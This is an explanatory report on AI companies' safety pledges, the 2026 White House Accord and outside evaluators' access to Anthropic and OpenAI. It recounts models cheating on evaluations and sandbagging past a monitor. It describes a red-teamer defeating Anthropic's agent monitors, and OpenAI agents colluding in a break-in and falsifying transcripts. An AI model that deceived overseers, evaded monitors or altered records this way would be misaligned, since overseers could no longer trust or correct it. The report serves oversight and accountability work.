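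People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change and argued for it publicly, and it had always said it would revise the policy. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that can repeal the pledge at that point was never bound by it. Outsiders also could not easily judge how close Anthropic was to having to pause when it removed the pledge. If it was close, it faced the temptation economists would predict, to escape a promise once the results look bad. Otherwise, its stated concern about competitors is easier to accept as the whole explanation.

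Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May. It published a marked-up comparison with each one, so readers can at least see what changed. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

### What the scorecards can't see

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the newest and broadest of these assessments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to June 3. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The table compares the index with the two other studies.

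| Study | What it scored | Standard | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | The 2023 White House commitments | Apple, 13% | Mean 53% | OpenAI, 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Risk management in established high-risk industries | Cohere, 8% | Median 18% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices, mostly from public evidence | Reviewers' judgement, on an absolute scale | Mistral, F | Median D− | Anthropic, C+ |

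OpenAI scored 83% in the first study, 33% in the second and a C in the third, mostly because the studies used different standards. OpenAI had publicly documented most of what it promised in 2023, but those promises were much less demanding than a nuclear regulator's requirements. Readers therefore can't learn much from a high compliance score unless they know what the company promised.

All three studies are based mainly on published documents, and none can check private results. The Future of Life Institute also used press reports and the questionnaire, but it acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. A developer could publish only its best scores without any of the three studies detecting it, and might even earn credit for publishing a safety test.

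Scoring companies on their documents can also rank them in the wrong order. A careful developer that writes little may score below a careless one that writes well, and Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. On their scale, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind because its framework made more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which also considered testing and research, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

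### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, were not among the six.

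The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including the risk that a model breaks into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outsider will then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board will receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

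Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories' statement that "implementing these controls and audits is critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". They committed to implementing them whether or not a law ever requires it.

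This goes further than the 2023 promise of testing by independent experts, because the outsider has to examine the company's controls as well as its models, and the findings have to reach the board. But the promises almost entirely concern conduct inside the company. Business Standard notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Because of the words "or evaluator", a company that already works with an outside testing group could also argue that it needs to do little more. Press accounts describe the auditor reporting to the board committee and mention no duty to publish the findings. If there is none, the public could learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

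The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### What a promise is worth without a penalty

The best argument for public commitments is that they take little effort and everyone can read them, so nobody has to negotiate access to a company's files or protect its secrets. Researchers found xAI's missing model card, Google's vanished number and the six absent frameworks by comparing a published promise with a public fact. Critics could not have objected to Anthropic's change of policy if Anthropic had never published the policy. Outsiders lose this advantage if the text stays private. In August 2026 the White House would not say whether it planned to publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White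 House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Public commitments can also spread to other companies and become legally binding. When one company commits to annual external audits, as the Emirati company G42 has, its rivals find it harder to call such audits impractical. GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

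The ease of making a public commitment is also its main weakness. If a promise takes no effort to make and breaking it has few consequences, a careless developer will sign it as readily as a careful one, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the signature about how careful a developer is. Two months before the Accord, the Future of Life Institute graded five of the six companies that later signed it, and their grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI.

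Vague wording makes a public commitment less reliable, since even a well-meaning company may not know what it has to do. In 2023 the signatories committed "generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, so Wang and colleagues had to devise their own tests of compliance. They warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. A penalty would help only if the promise were specific enough to break, and it might also tempt companies to write vaguer promises.

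Flexibility has some value while nobody knows which safeguards work. A company that commits in advance to a bad threshold may pause over a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one because it passed. Stelling and colleagues accept that today's frameworks may serve reasonably well as tools for a company's own learning, but they object to treating the frameworks as a means of holding companies to account. They suggest that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which would let a company correct a mistaken threshold but make it harder to present a weakened commitment as a correction.

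Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state what evidence would show that a company had met it, and that signatories report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027. In it, each company could name its auditor, list the systems and records the auditor examined, and say whether the auditor was free to publish.

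## How does a trusted intermediary check results that stay private?

The White House Accord leaves it to each company and its evaluator to decide what the evaluator may examine and publish. Within seven weeks of signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced such agreements and published some of the terms, which is unusual. Brundage and colleagues found that developers normally grant access through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see.

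Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as a way for the company to be publicly accountable while keeping sensitive material private. The developer can limit what the evaluator finds or discloses at almost every step between the first meeting and the published report.

### Choosing the claim

An evaluator first needs to know which claim it is checking. Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Mowshowitz (2026) on the blog thezvi, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement. The claims are that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

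These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single recorded attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but no search of the records could fully prove it, because the monitors might have missed an attempt. The claim about strong tests depends on how good the tests are.

Most safety claims are less precise. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Evaluators can partly address this by writing out the developer's argument themselves. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR summarised Anthropic's case before judging it.

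The agreed claim determines which of the five failures the evaluator will look for, though agreeing on it does not catch any of them. If the claim concerns the model that customers use, the evaluator has to find out which model that is. If it concerns one checkpoint, a developer could deploy something else without making the claim false. A developer could also keep a danger out of the review by making no claim about it.

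For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to examine the whole company, including its decision-making and computing hardware. A model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. METR took this approach in spring 2026, when it assessed four developers as companies rather than assessing particular models. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model was due.

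### Access to models and documents

An evaluator with the least access can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, as a customer would. One with more access can read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), test earlier checkpoints, switch off safeguards or examine the model's internal workings. Documents about training and testing help the evaluator interpret what it finds.

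Access to test records is the main defence against selective reporting, but the evaluator needs all of them, because a developer that chooses which records to hand over can leave out the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also see records of how a company allocates its computing power. These could help reveal an unreported test, since a test uses computing power whether or not anyone writes up the result. An evaluator can also compare a developer's private and public documents. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other non-public data.

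Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have less than this in its six-week pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see "select" tests of how models behave after training, a large number of transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but that list will omit any record Transluce did not know to ask for.

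To catch a developer that tests one model and deploys another, the evaluator needs access before release to identify the model and its safeguards, and again after release to check what customers receive. Developers change their safeguards and the surrounding software after release, so a single comparison soon goes out of date.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit what they share with an evaluator, because holding their secrets makes it a target. METR (2026) lets staff use most of its systems only from pre-approved devices, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. In August METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone had stolen a key giving paid access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers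 obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger without refusing access. A developer could show its most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary, though they would then have to trust the summary.

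### Talking to staff

Employees may know things that no document records, such as why the company abandoned a test or which checkpoint it nearly released. By interviewing them, an evaluator can uncover selective reporting or a switch of models, and learn which tests the staff consider weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

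How much an interview reveals depends on who chooses the employee and who else is listening. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

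The attestation rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But evaluators most need to hear from employees who think the company has hidden a bad result, and under the rule those employees could speak only with the company's knowledge. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews instead.

Even when a developer cooperates, an intermediary cannot check everything it is told. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. METR still had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and the review's methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game it.

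### Repeating the analysis

An evaluator can catch an invented or mistaken number by recalculating it from the raw data or running the test again. Running the test on the released model would also show whether that model's score matches the published one. To find out whether a test was too weak, the evaluator has to change it, for instance by trying better prompts or allowing more attempts. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models OpenAI makes available.

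If a company's training taught its model to game a benchmark it reports on, an outsider who reran the benchmark would get the same misleading score. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. That requires access to the training process as well as the finished model.

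METR will try part of this at OpenAI. It will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It will sample the run's checkpoints, the records of what the model did, and the monitors' reports.

The amount of material to review is a serious obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse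 than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access will make this problem worse unless evaluators also get more time and better tools.

### Drafts, redactions and disputes

Developers usually see an evaluator's findings before the public does. In the spring exercise, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. Brundage and colleagues think developers should have a structured chance to correct factual errors, as long as they can't influence the conclusions.

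An evaluator who sees a draft can also catch a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence while the developer still has time to fix the argument, as happened with Anthropic's February risk report. After METR reviewed the report, Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published both versions of its review, with an appendix listing the differences, and promised a further update if Anthropic's final text departed from the plan in a way that affected METR's opinion. Readers could therefore see how much METR had changed its assessment after hearing from Anthropic, which they couldn't have learned from the final version alone.

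Redaction comes next. It catches none of the five failures and can hide evidence of any of them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

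Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but thought the company had made the right call. The reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone doing it. But the redactions also leave outsiders with METR's judgement and little of the material they would need to form their own.

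An evaluator can reduce this problem by reviewing the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also assessed how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.

The full findings may still reach people with power over the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give unredacted reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

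That committee is also the highest level to which disputes can go. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company, and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. METR's agreement with Anthropic relies instead on METR's freedom to say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified. Neither agreement provides for an outside arbitrator who could order a company to release a disputed passage.

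### How much confidence an audit can support

Two audits may reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to help readers judge how much to trust each one.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this in January 2026 as the peak of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole company. At level 3, they would assume even less. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

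Suppose a developer says that it ran a safety test five times and its model passed every time. A level 1 auditor might check the five results and report that they support the claim, assuming there were no other runs. A level 2 auditor would also look through internal records and ask staff about other runs. A level 4 auditor would have to show that the developer had not hidden a sixth run anywhere on its computers.

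Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Levels 3 and 4 need technical methods and organisations that do not yet exist, so Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to take part in early trials. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have a professional interest in more auditing but also know from experience what current audits can't do.

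Auditors need time as well as access. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. Transluce will have six weeks and Apollo four months. For its November assessment, METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But more time isn't automatically better, because four months with records that the developer selected may support less confidence than a few weeks with all of them.

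Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, its software and its users change. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

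Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes it, and METR (2025), whose staff contributed to it, describes its subjects as independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report. Readers can then compare the terms OpenAI offered with the standard, though it doesn't oblige OpenAI to offer better ones.

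The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, takes a looser position and says companies should use outside assessment where appropriate. This allows for differences between risks, since few outsiders are qualified to judge some of them and a bad audit can give false comfort. But it lets the developer decide when an assessment is appropriate, and similar wording made the safety frameworks hard to verify.

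### The agreements of autumn 2026

A few days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A second Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying Anthropic had since become more open. Another source told Reuters that the talks were difficult because the information a company regards as its most valuable intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

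Anthropic divided its reviewers into three tiers. These reviewers include embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer's offices or systems. Reviewers in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

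METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier when Anthropic announced the scheme on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

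Reuters reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may redact them. Either way, Anthropic may redact much less than it could for METR's November assessment. That assessment began before the new scheme and is separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, if no review appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio is still working or has reached a conclusion that Anthropic did not want to release.

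On November 16, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the four agreements from the two companies with the clearest terms.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and SecureBio | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with systems access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Narrow review of one chapter of the August risk report | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
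| Staff approval | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each evaluator |
| Employee interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | Pre-approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Pre-approved researchers |
| Payment | None | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Anthropic must approve publication | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
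| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Only with approval | Two reports | Yes, except results on internal-only models |
| Appeals | METR can challenge redactions publicly | Unclear | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

Transluce can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, but OpenAI says this first phase concentrates on models during training and internal use. Transluce may examine at least one model that exists only inside the company. The board committee will see the results that Transluce cannot publish. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the public may not learn of it from the report.

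OpenAI's other two agreements serve different purposes. METR's study of the large training run is an independent check, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, of how well OpenAI monitors its models. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, will help OpenAI watch and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to tell outsiders whether OpenAI's claims are true.

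### OpenAI's pledge and its terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this on September 12, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. By then, details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field, and Anthropic had announced its plan for embedded evaluators.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators who run their own experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

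Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and that it gave each group different terms. Mowshowitz called all four groups good choices and was glad that OpenAI allowed the assessments without being forced to, but he concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment.

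OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They plausibly do support those commitments, since the Accord specifies little about how much an assessor must see. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge to the weaker promise in the Accord.

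OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied to the critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally.

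The reply is partly convincing. These are first pilots, the evaluators accepted the terms, and OpenAI says in its announcement that assessors can see some source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints, which few outsiders have ever seen. AEF-1 covers third-party evaluations in general and doesn't settle how an outsider should work inside a company's offices. But the lack of a standard was just as apparent when Altman made the pledge in September, and in October Anthropic gave METR something much closer to what he had described.

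Transluce and OpenAI plan to conduct a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

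## What have outside reviews of developers' results found?

METR has written most of the detailed public reviews of AI developers' safety claims. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed all or part of four Anthropic risk reports and measured how fast the company's research was speeding up. It also assessed the danger from AI agents inside four companies and investigated an incident at OpenAI. METR usually accepted the developer's conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument for it. The main exception was Anthropic's August 2026 report, which METR thought understated how much the company's research had accelerated.

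### A wrong answer about training

The October 2025 review concerned the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic claimed was very low but not negligible. Anthropic defined sabotage as a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, including a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions inside a government. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

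Besides the unredacted report, Anthropic gave METR a critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR planned private interviews with employees who had not seen those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

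The checklist led to an important correction about a model's chain of thought, which developers read to look for bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to write what its trainers like to see, and its reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had not looked into METR's precise question carefully enough at first, but METR did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

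METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic placed too much confidence in its alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits meant to reveal bad goals, because Opus 4 might recognise that it was being tested or have a bad goal without ever writing about it. METR considered this unlikely to matter much because the model's abilities were limited. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data would be too complex for the model, since the difficulty of those tasks depends on the company's own precautions.

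An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Between the two versions, Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, although METR had added some new ones to the list.

Anthropic withheld little from the public in this case. It marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Only two affected METR's own assessment: an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind Opus 4 had grown since an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. METR relied on Anthropic for the computing estimate and could not directly verify it, so readers had to trust both organizations.

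### More doubts about a more capable model

Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of its internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had more doubts about the argument this time. It rated itself "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

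Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise them. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if nobody has measured how often the model recognises that it is being tested and how that changes its behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour it knew about, some of which Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had used different set-ups and checks for the two models. None of this was strong evidence of a dangerous goal, but if the assessment had missed mild problems, it might also have missed worse ones.

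METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three initially said that this was likely, and two said that it was already possible. After following up with these five, Anthropic counted their answers as negative and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher.

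Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's concerns and raised others. The company had used an AI system to scan its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them but that staff had done a basic check of those, which METR found fairly reassuring. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on subtle sabotage and said the model was probably less capable of such sabotage than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

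In this report, Anthropic used footnotes to give a reason for each redaction. METR thought publishing the five redacted passages would harm the company without telling the public much more about the risk, though it believed Anthropic could safely release part of one. METR did not assess whether the company should have published what it had shared only in correspondence. A review of redactions covers text that a developer wrote and then removed, so it can miss important evidence that the developer never put in the report.

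METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging the same report before launch would not have had that evidence.

### When the published evidence is not enough

METR's review of May 2026 covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, the company claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The company again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. This time METR received the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

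The lowest answer employees could choose was that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold within three months, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. The company also followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it was relying only on the company's summaries.

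The extra material also exposed a mistake in METR's earlier review. In March, METR had written that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones, but Anthropic later disclosed that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated Anthropic's error because it had not yet seen the details behind the summary.

METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in that report. Anthropic's private material made the risk look lower but was not enough to persuade METR. METR eventually agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

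Anthropic argued that its models could not fully automate AI research. METR also objected that research could speed up enough to be dangerous even without full automation, if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis and people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, which is now reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, earlier published a pilot review of the company's previous risk report, according to Reuters.

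METR rated the main claims in each report separately. The table counts its ratings in the final version of each review. The claims vary in breadth, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Claims that METR rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims it fully agreed with | 14 | 10 | 4 |
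| Significant issues remaining | 3 | 6 | 4 |

All ten significant issues remaining in the two 2026 reviews concerned Anthropic's reasoning, not missing information. Some were visible without private access. For example, anyone reading the February report could have pointed out that research might speed up dangerously without full automation.

### Questions the developer did not write

In those three reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR chose its own question for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could deliberately cause harm. The assessment covered the four weeks starting on February 16. METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and reviewed private evidence. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial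 control.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and defeated the software that the company uses to monitor its agents with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

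METR's conclusion concerns the models of early 2026, and it depends on a model's reasoning giving monitors useful information. In OpenAI's later sandbagging test of GPT-6 Astra, a monitor missed most of the deliberately wrong answers. That result is a reason for caution about newer models, but it does not show that METR was wrong about the earlier ones.

Outside testing does not always produce an answer. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the measurement was inconclusive. The developer of such a model could truthfully say that METR had tested it, but the test would not be evidence that the model was safe.

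METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the Hugging Face break-in, an incident rather than a developer's claim. It answers seven questions about what OpenAI's agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The review did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

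METR's understanding of the incident depended heavily on how much data OpenAI gave it. In its first private report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back. In a second report, they noted gaps, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They did not learn until this third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name.

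By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Investigators therefore have to consider whether an AI system or the company has altered the evidence.

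The investigators relied on AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable", and this affects some findings more than others. Readers can judge a quoted passage of an agent's reasoning for themselves. They have less reason to trust the graphs of what the messages were about, because an AI system sorted the messages into categories. METR had to merge two of the categories because the system was especially bad at telling them apart.

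METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 of them and removed some numbers, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that redactions would not reveal. It knew that a damaging investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages this changed.

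### Was Anthropic's research accelerating?

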